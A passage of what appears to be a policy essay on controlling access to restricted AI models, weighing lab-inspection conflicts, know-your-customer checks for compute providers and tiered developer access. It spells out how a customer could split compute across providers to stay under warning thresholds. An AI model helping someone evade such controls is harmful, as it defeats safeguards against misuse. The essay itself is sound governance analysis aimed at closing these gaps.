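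The government has a conflict of interest when it inspects its own laboratories, and it would have the same conflict with AI. The CDC and the Department of Agriculture both own laboratories on the register, and they had agreed that the CDC would lead inspections of the department's laboratories. But GAO found that the department had led at least three of those inspections itself, which officials said was an oversight. US agencies also use restricted models, so an AI inspectorate would need a firmer separation from the agencies it inspects.

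Pathogen controls may give a false sense of security, because many select agents occur in nature and, as Morse notes, people with some microbiological training can isolate them there. Restricting Mythos has the same weakness if other developers build comparable models and do not restrict them, because an attacker whom Anthropic refuses can use one of those models instead.

### Customer checks for computing providers

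Most proposals for identifying AI users borrow from banking, where know-your-customer checks help detect money laundering. In 2023, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed applying these checks to companies that rent out the computing power needed to train advanced models. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) summarises their plan, under which providers would report a customer's identity, staff and intended use.

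*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes Egan and Heim's proposal to apply the checks to customers whose computing use exceeds a threshold. The provider would add up the hours each customer used its chips and set warnings at fractions of the threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. The paper's main objection is that a customer can split its work between providers. If each provider's warning came at 50% of the threshold, a customer could use 30% at each of four providers and exceed the threshold by 20% without triggering a warning. The providers or an authority would have to combine records from all four to see the total.

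*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) goes further. It proposes that providers log all use under verified identities and refuse large amounts of computing power to anyone unverified, while regulators inspect customer records, usage logs and the providers' systems. This would make it harder to hide false records. But many governments would have to impose the same duty, or customers could move to a country without it. The rules also would not cover a developer that owned its own data centre.

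Heim and other colleagues argued in 2024 that computing providers could also secure AI systems, keep records, verify developers' claims and enforce rules. *Beyond Training* (2026) contrasts this with Alexander's argument that capable models with openly available weights make such controls partly obsolete, because people can run them without going through a few large cloud companies.

That objection is weaker for Mythos, whose weights Anthropic keeps on servers. However, identifying computing customers would do little to show who has access to restricted models. It might reveal someone training a rival to Mythos, but it would show who was using Mythos itself only where a cloud platform resold access.

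### Customer checks and tiers for AI developers

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by researchers at Google DeepMind, proposes that developers vet people who want to use a model with dual-use abilities and set technical controls on what each user can reach. The paper points to US banks, which must form a "reasonable belief" that they know each customer's true identity and may also examine past transactions.

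The main difficulty is that knowing who someone is gives little evidence of what they intend to do. A bank can compare a payment with years of earlier ones, but a developer has no record of how an applicant has used a new AI model. Developers could partly solve this by starting recipients in a lower access tier and widening their access after some months of use consistent with their stated purpose.

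In *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), Shaun Ee and colleagues at the think tank IAPS proposed *differential access*, which would give cyber defenders better tools than attackers. Developers would promote wide use of lower-risk abilities among defenders, manage access to riskier ones by tier, and by default limit the most dangerous to a few vetted users. The tiers that Anthropic and OpenAI introduced in 2026 follow much the same logic.

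Small defenders may need the most help but find it hardest to pass the checks. A rural hospital, for example, may have no security team to describe in an application, let alone one that qualifies for a higher tier. The hospital could still benefit through a vetted contractor, but it would depend on the contractor to act on any findings.

The DeepMind paper's example from biology is companies that make synthetic DNA. US guidance recommends that they screen orders against databases of known pathogens and check that the customer is a legitimate member of the scientific community. An AI developer could similarly vet researchers before relaxing a model's biological safeguards and continue to screen their requests afterward.

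Vetting by affiliation could exclude capable researchers outside well-known institutions and admit dishonest ones inside them. Applicants can also forge an affiliation, as Harris did with his letterhead in 1995. A developer should therefore confirm each application with the institution, using contact details it found independently, and keep screening requests after approval. Neither check would cover biological models with openly available weights.
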